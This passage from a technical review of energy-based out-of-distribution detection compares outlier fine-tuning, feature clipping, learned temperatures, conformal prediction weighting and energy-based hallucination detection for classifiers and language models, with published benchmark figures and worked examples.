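| SVHN (house numbers) | 47.9% | 9.6% | 10.4% | 4.7% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 53.4% | 42.3% | 54.0% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 54.1% | 65.6% | 77.5% |

Energy fine-tuning and the discriminator show the pattern the theorem predicts. Both almost perfectly reject new photographs from the collection that supplied the outliers, but do worse than an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-100. The AUROC there was 76.9% after energy fine-tuning, compared with 89.6% for the ordinary classifier's softmax confidence. Outlier Exposure avoided this loss, probably because its score also depends on the classifier's certainty.

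Using outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, Liu and colleagues raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 87%, for the plain energy score, to 94%. The CIFAR images came from that collection, so its remaining images are unusually good stand-ins for CIFAR-100. The two experiments differ in other training details, but together they suggest that the same loss can help or harm detection of near images, depending on the outliers.

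In Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiments, energy fine-tuning had an average FPR95 of 18.6% over seven test sets, compared with 15.2% for Outlier Exposure. On CIFAR-100 the averages were almost equal, at 35.9% and 35.0%, but energy fine-tuning lowered classification accuracy from 77.2% to 73.5%. The comparison may be unfair to energy fine-tuning, because Bitterwolf and colleagues fine-tuned for only ten passes and trained the Outlier Exposure networks with outliers from the start. Still, the results show that energy fine-tuning's advantage over Outlier Exposure, which Liu and colleagues reported, depends on the set-up.

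A discriminator can also learn the wrong difference. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that if familiar images and outliers were resized by different methods, a network can separate them perfectly by the traces resizing leaves and learn nothing useful about their content.

### Clipping unusually large features

Other ways to widen the gap don't need outliers. ReAct, a method from 2021, caps each feature's value before the last layer computes the logits. It relies on the idea that unfamiliar inputs sometimes produce a few abnormally large features, which can raise the energy score even when most of the expected features are missing.

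Suppose the largest logit is the sum of three features, and the other logits are small enough to ignore. A familiar photograph has the features (4, 5, 3) and scores 12. An unfamiliar image has (1, 1, 12) and scores 14, so the energy score wrongly ranks it as more familiar. Clipping every feature at 5 leaves the photograph's score at 12 and reduces the unfamiliar image's score to 7.

*Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduces BATS, a method that clips both unusually high and unusually low feature values. The limits come from batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales each feature to a learned mean μ and standard deviation σ. BATS keeps each feature between μ − λσ and μ + λσ, where λ is now a cut-off the user chooses.

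"Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Typical Features" argues that a classifier handles extreme feature values badly because such values are rare in training, which makes the scores of some familiar images erratic. Its method, BATS, clips these values to make the scores less variable. Clipping a Gaussian feature at one standard deviation either side of its mean roughly halves its variance. But clipping also distorts the feature, and too low a cut-off erases the differences that the detector needs. With a very high cut-off, BATS becomes the plain energy score.

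Both methods reduced the average FPR95 on all the networks they tested, including these:

| Network | Training data | Energy score | With ReAct | With BATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 58.16% | 32.22% | 27.11% |
| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | 50.85% | 35.45% | 29.54% |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 60.00% | 46.70% | 41.09% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 37.01% | 33.84% | 29.96% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 70.20% | 58.12% | 52.73% |

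Tiny ImageNet, whose photographs of objects most resemble the training data, was a consistent exception to the average improvement. Both ReAct and BATS raised its FPR95 on all four CIFAR networks that Zhu, Chen and colleagues tested. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it rose from 15.2% to 22.8% with ReAct and to 17.8% with BATS. An image similar to the training data may score high because it contains ordinary amounts of familiar features, which clipping doesn't remove.

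Neither method requires retraining, but both need a well-chosen cut-off, and BATS needs batch normalisation layers. For networks without these layers, Zhu, Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the limits from training images. The gain also depends on the network. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024), LeVine, Pikus and colleagues could not reproduce ReAct's published ImageNet results on a ResNetv2-101. In their test, ReAct lowered the FPR95 only from 71.0% to 68.6%, and the AUROC fell from 82.7% to 81.3%.

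### A temperature for each input

LeVine and colleagues' method, AbeT, uses a different temperature for every input. A small added layer computes the temperature T(x), a number between 0 and 1, from the feature vector. Each logit is the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and the class's weight vector, divided by T(x). The network learns T(x) through the ordinary cross-entropy loss. A low temperature sharpens the probabilities, which reduces the loss when the prediction is right, while a higher one flattens them, which limits the loss when the prediction is wrong.

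The usual formula for the energy score at a temperature also multiplies the logarithm by T. AbeT leaves this factor out, because it works against the division inside the exponentials. In an invented example with three classes, a familiar image receives a low temperature and an unfamiliar one a higher temperature:

| Image | Cosines | T(x) | Score with the factor T(x) | AbeT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
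| Familiar | (0.9, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.90 | 9.00 |
| Unfamiliar | (0.8, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.97 | 1.94 |

The unfamiliar image scores higher when the factor is included, but removing it lets the temperature separate the two images clearly. On CIFAR-100, this change reduced AbeT's average FPR95 from 76.1% to 31.2%.

Compared with the plain energy score of an ordinary network, AbeT reduced the average FPR95 from 39.7% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10, from 70.5% to 31.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 71.0% to 40.0% on ImageNet. When LeVine and colleagues kept AbeT's learned temperature but used ordinary logits instead of cosines, the CIFAR-10 average was 30.4%, so about two thirds of the improvement there depended on the cosines. The plain energy score was better than AbeT on one test set, LSUN-Crop, for both CIFAR datasets.

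AbeT adds only about 1% to the running time, but a developer has to build it into the network before training. LeVine and colleagues find that AbeT learns to treat unfamiliar inputs like the training examples the network misclassifies, so it fails when there are too few of them. On a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on textures, the AUROC was 95.5% after three passes through the data, when training accuracy was 88%. After eight passes, training accuracy had reached 98% and the AUROC had fallen to 7.9%, meaning that when a digit was paired with a texture, the detector rated the texture as more familiar about 92% of the time.

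### Altered images instead of outliers

*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* returns to fine-tuning but makes its own substitutes for outliers. It rotates familiar images, shuffles or cuts out parts of them, blurs them, adds noise or reduces them to edges. Its method, OEST*, then trains the network to give intact images higher energy scores than altered ones, with the loss

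−log σ((S(x) − S(x⁺))/β)

Here x is an intact image, x⁺ is an altered one, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The published formula lacks the minus sign, without which training would push the intact image's score below the altered one's. With β = 1, the loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal and 0.05 if the intact image scores 3 points higher.

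The paper prefers this to fixed margins because raising S(x) does not necessarily raise the density that the model implies. The normalising constant Z also changes during fine-tuning, but it cancels in a difference between two scores. Bitterwolf and colleagues' theorem weakens this objection, since fine-tuning with margins can produce a good discriminator whatever happens to Z. The stronger argument for the new loss is its results. These FPR95 values are for ResNet-18 networks, averaged over three runs, with the same kinds of altered images for both losses:

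| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Energy score, no fine-tuning | Fixed margins | OEST* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Average of six sets | 48.24% | 15.61% | 15.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | Average of six sets | 56.26% | 49.78% | 39.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 only | 59.21% | 63.35% | 69.94% |

Classification accuracy stayed within half a point of its original value. On CIFAR-10, the two losses performed almost equally, so nearly all the benefit came from the altered images. On CIFAR-100, OEST* was clearly better on average but made CIFAR-10 photographs harder to detect.

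The theorem suggests why. Fine-tuning on altered images trains the network to separate intact photographs from damaged ones, and CIFAR-10 photographs are intact. The same training also lowers the scores of familiar objects that are blurred or rotated, which helps only if the detector is meant to reject them.

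## Does free energy tell whether a prediction is right?

A classifier can mislabel a familiar input. For example, a blurred photograph of a cat may come from the same source as the training data and still receive the label "dog". An operator who relies on the labels wants to catch both these errors and unfamiliar inputs. A score that is good at detecting one can be poor at detecting the other.

The earlier photograph of an animal that could be a cat or a dog has a high energy score, which correctly marks it as familiar. But the network gives its prediction only a 62% chance of being right.

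If a classifier's probabilities were exactly right for every image, the chance that its prediction is correct would equal its softmax confidence, and no other score could better rank right predictions above wrong ones. Real classifiers' probabilities are not exact, so the energy score could still help detect errors, but only if the level of the logits contains information about mistakes that is missing from the probabilities.

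### Errors on familiar images

In selective classification, a classifier withholds its answer when a score is too low. Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested several such scores on a ResNet-50 in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*. They trained the network five times on ImageNet-200 and averaged the results. It misclassified 19% of familiar test images.

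In the table, the AUROC is the chance that a correctly classified familiar image scores above an image that the system should reject. The FPR95 is the share of images to be rejected that the system wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the correctly classified familiar images.

| Images to reject | Softmax confidence, AUROC | Energy score, AUROC | Softmax confidence, FPR95 | Energy score, FPR95 |
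|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified familiar images | 90.4% | 82.1% | 52.1% | 69.8% |
| Similar ImageNet classes | 85.6% | 82.0% | 59.7% | 68.7% |
| iNaturalist | 94.2% | 94.1% | 33.2% | 31.7% |
| Textures | 92.9% | 95.4% | 36.6% | 22.5% |
| Bowel tissue under a microscope | 94.9% | 99.1% | 30.3% | 5.0% |
| Average of nine unfamiliar sets | 91.0% | 92.1% | 43.3% | 35.3% |

Softmax confidence is 8.4 points better than the energy score at finding errors, while the energy score is only 1.1 points better at finding unfamiliar inputs, averaged across the unfamiliar sets. Entropy, which also uses only the softmax probabilities, had an AUROC of 90.1% for errors.

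Xia and Bouganis also found a flaw in how researchers usually compare the scores. In a standard detection test, the goal is to accept all familiar images, including those the network misclassifies. Softmax confidence is low for many of the misclassified images, so rejecting them counts as a failure. The energy score places them closer to the correctly classified images, which improves its result. On iNaturalist, this effect produced the energy score's advantage in the standard test. That advantage almost vanishes in the table above, where the goal is to accept only correct predictions.

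The better choice therefore depends on how often unfamiliar inputs arrive. When a system has to reject both errors and unfamiliar images, its overall AUROC is the average of the two separate AUROCs, weighted by the number of images of each kind. With the figures above, the energy score has the higher overall AUROC only if errors make up less than about 11% of the images to reject. Since this network misclassifies 19% of familiar images, more than about 60% of all incoming images would have to be unfamiliar. This calculation assumes that accepting an error and accepting an unfamiliar image are equally serious. An operator who considers unfamiliar images much more dangerous could prefer the energy score at a lower share.

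*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found a similar difference between softmax confidence and the maximum logit, which usually behaves like the energy score. Its tables rank scores by how well they detect a classifier's failures. On familiar test images, softmax confidence ranked higher on five of six datasets and tied on the other. On CIFAR-100, for example, softmax confidence ranked 3rd and the maximum logit 10th. When the test for a CIFAR-10 network included new classes from Tiny ImageNet, the maximum logit ranked 1st and softmax confidence 8th.

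### Scores that combine both signals

Since neither score is best at both tasks, Xia and Bouganis combine softmax confidence with a second score that responds to familiarity, such as the feature norm or the residual. The residual measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the directions in which familiar features mainly vary. Neither the feature norm nor the residual helps much in predicting whether a familiar image is classified correctly, and their AUROCs for detecting errors are about 48%.

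Simply adding two scores works badly here. ViM adds the residual, with a suitable weight, to the energy score. It reached an average AUROC of 92.3% on the unfamiliar sets but only 80.6% on errors. The method that Xia and Bouganis propose, SIRC, uses the second score only when it is unusually low:

combined score = −(1 − c) × (1 + exp(−(z + 3)))

Here c is the softmax confidence, and z is how many standard deviations the second score is above its average for familiar images. For an image with an average second score, z is 0 and the last factor is 1.05, so the ranking follows softmax confidence. If the second score is five standard deviations below average, the factor is 8.4. An image with 95% confidence then ranks the same as an average image with 60% confidence.

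With the residual as the second score, SIRC reduced the average FPR95 on unfamiliar images from 43.3% to 35.0%, about the same as the energy score. Its FPR95 on errors was 52.1%, the same as for softmax confidence alone. Replacing softmax confidence with entropy lowered SIRC's FPR95 on unfamiliar images further, to 30.1%, but raised it slightly on errors, to 54.0%.

The combination also limits the damage when the second score fails. On frames from bowel examinations, the residual alone had an AUROC of 38%, worse than guessing. ViM's FPR95 was 44.6%, compared with 14.2% for the plain energy score. Adding the residual to entropy through SIRC raised the FPR95 only from 17.6% to 18.1%. However, SIRC cannot flag an image with a confidence of exactly 1, which gets the highest possible score, 0, no matter how unusual its features are.

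### How conformal prediction works

Akhavan Attar and colleagues combine the signals for a different purpose. Their system accepts every input and returns more labels when the prediction is less certain.

Conformal prediction starts with a trained classifier and a calibration set, which is a set of labelled examples not used in training. It also needs a nonconformity score V(x, y), which is high when label y fits input x badly. The simplest such score, LAC, is 1 minus the label's softmax probability.

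Suppose we have 99 calibration examples and want the prediction sets to contain the true label 90% of the time. We compute V for each example with its true label, sort the 99 values, and take the 90th smallest as the threshold, or quantile. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose V is at or below this threshold.

If the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which puts the true label in the set. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, although its sets will be larger.

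Akhavan Attar and colleagues mainly study three other nonconformity scores. Adaptive Prediction Sets, or APS, adds up the probabilities of all labels more likely than y, then adds a random fraction of y's own probability. Take that fraction as one half and the quantile as 0.95:

| Image | Cat | Dog | Car | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, with logits (5, 2, 1) | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.99 | cat |
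| Cat or dog, with logits (10, 9.5, 0) | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | cat, dog |

The ambiguous image rightly gets a larger set. RAPS, a regularised version, adds a penalty of 0.2 for each place a label ranks below second. SAPS uses the largest probability plus a similar rank penalty, instead of adding up many small, unreliable probabilities.

All of these scores depend on softmax probabilities. Akhavan Attar and colleagues argue that an overconfident prediction can therefore produce a misleadingly small set, and they use the energy score to correct this.

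### Does the energy score fall with difficulty?

For this correction to work, the energy score has to be lower for harder images. Akhavan Attar and colleagues measure an image's difficulty by where its true label ranks in the network's predictions, so a correctly classified image has difficulty 1. On the CIFAR-100 test set, a ResNet-56's energy scores tended to fall as difficulty rose.

They also state as a theorem (Theorem 2.2) that the average energy score decreases strictly from each level of difficulty to the next. Each of the proof's three steps has a gap.

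The maximum logit M(x) and the energy score S(x) can rank images differently, so the bounds M(x) ≤ S(x) ≤ M(x) + log K don't justify concluding that a result about the maximum logit will also hold for the energy score. An image with 100 logits of 4 has an energy score of 8.6, while an image with one logit of 6 and 99 very low ones has a score of 6.0. Harder images tend to spread their probability over more classes, which raises their energy scores relative to their maximum logits.

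The next step in the proof is that training raises the correct logit, which for images of difficulty 1 is also the maximum logit. However, the loss depends only on differences between logits, so it does not fix their level.

The argument's last step assumes that a well-trained, well-calibrated classifier is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. This is reasonable for softmax confidence, but it doesn't determine which images have larger logits. It is also only about right and wrong predictions, so it cannot show that difficulty 5 has a higher average than difficulty 20. The support for the claim therefore comes from the measured distributions.

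Akhavan Attar and colleagues also give a more intuitive reason, based on a small network they trained on two concentric classes of points. Softmax confidence soon levelled off near 100%, while the energy score kept rising with distance from the boundary between the classes. This distance is a plausible sign that a familiar input is easy to classify, but the same rise would also give an input far beyond the training data a high energy score and a small prediction set.

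### A separate threshold for each input

The new method multiplies the nonconformity score by a weight calculated from the energy score:

V_new(x, y) = V(x, y) × softplus(S(x)), where softplus(S) = log(1 + exp S)

Softplus is smooth and always positive. It is almost equal to S when S is large, equals 0.69 at S = 0, and approaches zero when S is very negative. A negative weight would reverse the order of the labels, and the worst label would enter the set first.

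We recompute the quantile q from the weighted calibration scores. A label then enters the set if V(x, y) × softplus(S(x)) ≤ q, which is the same as

V(x, y) ≤ q / softplus(S(x))

The method therefore keeps the original scores and gives each input its own threshold. The table uses a quantile of 13 as an example. Its first two rows are the easy and hard CIFAR-100 images described earlier, and the other two are invented.

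| Energy score | Threshold for V(x, y) |
|---|---|
| 32.49 | 0.40 |
| 14.08 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 2.60 |

A quantile of 13 would be too low for a real system in which most images resembled the first. That image has a softmax confidence of 1.0, so the APS score of its top label equals the random fraction. The score would exceed 0.40 in 60% of cases, leaving the set empty. Calibration prevents this from happening too often by raising the quantile until the sets contain the required share of true labels.

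The guarantee still holds because the weight depends only on the input and the trained network, so the weighted scores of the calibration examples and the new example remain equally likely to appear in any order.

### Set sizes on familiar images

Akhavan Attar and colleagues compared average set sizes over ten trials, with ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 on the other datasets. Each cell gives the size without and then with the energy weight, and smaller is better:

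| Data | Target coverage | APS | RAPS | SAPS | LAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 3.17 → 3.16 | 3.13 → 3.13 | 2.87 → 2.87 | 2.54 → 2.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | 95% | 6.91 → 6.49 | 8.17 → 6.18 | 7.47 → 5.94 | 5.26 → 5.21 |
| ImageNet | 90% | 1.60 → 1.66 | 1.77 → 1.76 | 1.67 → 1.66 | 1.49 → 1.48 |
| ImageNet | 99% | 39.08 → 32.93 | 37.01 → 31.47 | 35.97 → 30.24 | 14.79 → 13.89 |
| Places365 | 95% | 14.28 → 12.98 | 14.37 → 12.67 | 14.11 → 12.51 | 11.36 → 11.11 |

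At 90% coverage on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the energy weight makes almost no difference to the size of the prediction sets, though it slightly enlarges the APS sets on ImageNet. It helps more at higher coverage targets. At 95% on CIFAR-100, it makes the RAPS sets about a quarter smaller.

Tuning explains part of the gain. Akhavan Attar and colleagues tuned the softmax temperature for every method, but the weighted versions have a second temperature, for the energy score. When that temperature is high enough, every input gets nearly the same weight, so the search for the best setting includes something very close to the unweighted method. The penalty in RAPS also matters. On Places365, lowering it from 0.2 to 0.05 reduced the set size without the energy weight from 14.05 to 13.13, about two thirds of the reduction from the energy weight at 0.2. The energy weight still gave smaller sets at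 all 35 combinations of penalty settings they tried.

LAC without any energy weight produces smaller sets than the energy-weighted versions of APS, RAPS and SAPS on all three datasets and at all four coverage targets tested. On ImageNet at 99% coverage, plain LAC's sets contain 14.79 labels on average, while the smallest average among the weighted alternatives is 30.24.

The usual objection to LAC, which Akhavan Attar and colleagues repeat, is that its sets don't adapt to difficulty. Their own results for ImageNet at 99% coverage suggest otherwise. (The last LAC row averages three groups that they report separately.)

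| Rank of the true label | Share of images | APS set size | LAC set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 39.1 → 32.3 | 10.8 → 9.2 |
| 2–3 | 13% | 38.4 → 35.0 | 21.5 → 20.6 |
| 4–6 | 3% | 37.9 → 36.5 | 32.1 → 33.0 |
| 7–10 | 2% | 37.7 → 37.1 | 38.2 → 40.0 |
| 11–100 | 2% | 37.5 → 37.8 | 46.9 → 50.9 |

Without the energy weight, APS gives slightly larger sets to easy images than to hard ones. The weight corrects this fault almost entirely by shrinking the sets of easy images. For the hardest group in the table, it increases the average APS set by less than half a label, and the sets contain the true label 76% of the time with or without it. Even without the weight, LAC's sets are more than four times as large for this group as for the easiest images.

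The 99% coverage guarantee is an average over all images, so it allows 76% coverage for a difficult group. The APS sets never contained the true label for the 66 images where it ranked below 100th, with or without the energy weight.

### Set sizes on unfamiliar images

A prediction set could also warn the user about an unfamiliar input. Akhavan Attar and colleagues want such an input to produce either a large set or an empty one, and to avoid small sets that suggest confidence. They calibrated the CIFAR-100 network on familiar images and gave it scenes from Places365:

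| Score | Coverage target | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS | 90% | 3.17 → 3.16 | 6.18 → 86.76 |
| RAPS | 90% | 3.13 → 3.13 | 3.70 → 5.53 |
| SAPS | 90% | 2.87 → 2.87 | 3.78 → 5.55 |
| APS | 95% | 6.91 → 6.49 | 14.91 → 93.40 |
| RAPS | 95% | 8.17 → 6.18 | 8.95 → 9.05 |
| SAPS | 95% | 7.47 → 5.94 | 8.82 → 9.53 |

APS behaves so differently because its scores are sums of probabilities, which can never exceed 1. Once an input's threshold passes 1, all 100 labels enter the set. RAPS scores have no such ceiling because the penalty keeps growing with rank, reaching 0.2 × 98 = 19.6 for the 100th label. If the first few labels hold nearly all the probability, RAPS admits about three labels at a threshold of 1.30 and nine or ten at 2.60. The penalty that keeps RAPS sets short for familiar images also suppresses the warning that a large set would give for unfamiliar ones.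 SAPS has a similar penalty and a similar result.

A user would have trouble acting on the RAPS result, because sets of five or six labels are fairly common among familiar images, where the average is about three at the same coverage target.

The APS result is much clearer. Set sizes cannot exceed 100, so an average of 86.76 for the unfamiliar scenes means that at least 73% of them received 50 or more labels. The average of 3.16 for familiar images means that at most 6.3% of them did. A detector that rejected every input with 50 or more labels would therefore accept at least 93% of familiar images and at most 27% of the scenes. In Liu and colleagues' tests on a CIFAR-100 network, the energy score accepted 80.6% of Places365 images at the 95% threshold. The networks differ, and the teams may have prepared the images differently, but a gap this large is surprising and needs to be repeated independently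 before anyone relies on it.

None of these sets has guaranteed coverage. The counting argument requires the new example to come from the same source as the calibration examples, so that any order of their scores is equally likely. An unfamiliar input breaks this condition. If its true class is not among the 100 labels, even a set containing all 100 will miss it. If the input shows a known class in a new setting, the set can contain the right label, but sets for such inputs may do so more or less often than the target rate.

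### Training text classifiers with an energy

In *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2021) used free energy to make the softmax confidence of language classifiers more accurate. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained text encoder, on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Alongside the usual loss, they trained the network to give real sentences a lower energy than sentences produced by GPT-2, an early language model. In one version, the energy was minus the LogSumExp of the classifier's logits, the same quantity as F(x).

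They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of its predictions that are correct. Across nine test sets, the LogSumExp version reduced this error from 10.2% to 6.3% and left average performance almost unchanged. Ordinary temperature scaling reached 7.2% and another method reached 5.2%, but both needed held-out labelled examples.

On the film reviews, sentences with higher energy received less confident predictions. In one example, from a version that uses the maximum logit, the network's confidence about a high-energy review fell from 99.4% to 65.5%, while its confidence about a low-energy review hardly changed. He and colleagues did not see this pattern in every dataset, so it may not explain why calibration improved.

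### Doubtful answers from language models

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and at each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers call a fluent but false answer a hallucination. Detecting hallucinations is a form of error detection, because the familiarity of a question does not determine whether the answer is true.

Semantic entropy, a softmax-based method, samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups' probabilities. If the answers differ in meaning, the entropy is high and the system flags the question. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes the method as state of the art but compute-intensive, because it needs many sampled answers. The paper proposes a Bayesian estimate that performs as well with 41% fewer samples on average.

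More samples don't help if a model keeps repeating the same mistake. All the answers then fall into one group and the semantic entropy is zero, which looks like certainty. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, answered a set of Chinese factual questions, about 44% of its unanimous answers were wrong.

Their alternative gives each token in an answer an energy equal to minus its logit, and averages these energies over the answer. A group's energy is the sum of its answers' averages divided by the total number of sampled answers. Suppose four of five answers are "Paris", with an average token logit of 20, and one is "Lyon", with an average of 21. The energies are −16 for "Paris" and −4.2 for "Lyon". Lower energy means a more reliable answer, so the method rewards agreement as well as large logits. It would penalise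 agreement if the logits were negative.

This is not the free energy F(x), although the two are related. Rearranging the softmax formula gives

logit of the chosen token = S(x) + log(probability of the chosen token)

where S(x) is the energy score over the whole vocabulary at that step. Semantic energy therefore adds a familiarity signal to an ordinary measure of confidence.

Ma and colleagues compared it with semantic entropy on two models. The AUROC here is the chance that a correct answer ranks as more reliable than an incorrect one:

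| Model | Questions | Semantic entropy | Semantic energy | Semantic energy, unanimous answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 71.6% | 76.1% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | English | 69.6% | 74.8% | 62.1% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | Chinese | 77.4% | 80.2% | 58.9% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | English | 75.1% | 81.0% | 65.8% |

Semantic energy is better by 2.8 to 5.9 points across all questions, but it is still a weak filter. At a threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers, it also accepts 64% to 75% of incorrect ones.

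When the answers are unanimous, semantic entropy is always zero, so its AUROC is 50%. Any signal that has some information about correctness would beat it. The average log probability of the tokens might beat it without using the level of the logits. Semantic energy includes that average, so comparing it with semantic entropy doesn't show how much the S(x) term contributes. Scoring the same answers once by average log probability and once by average S(x) would separate the two terms' contributions.

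Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits are not strictly energies. They write that cross-entropy training ignores the "scale" of the logits, and that only the initial weights and regularisation make them behave like energies. The loss does depend on scale, but adding the same constant to every logit leaves it unchanged. Their concern is still valid, because a constant that varied from token to token would change the semantic energy without changing any probability. A strong enough penalty on log Z would also hold S(x) near zero and remove most of the familiarity signal.
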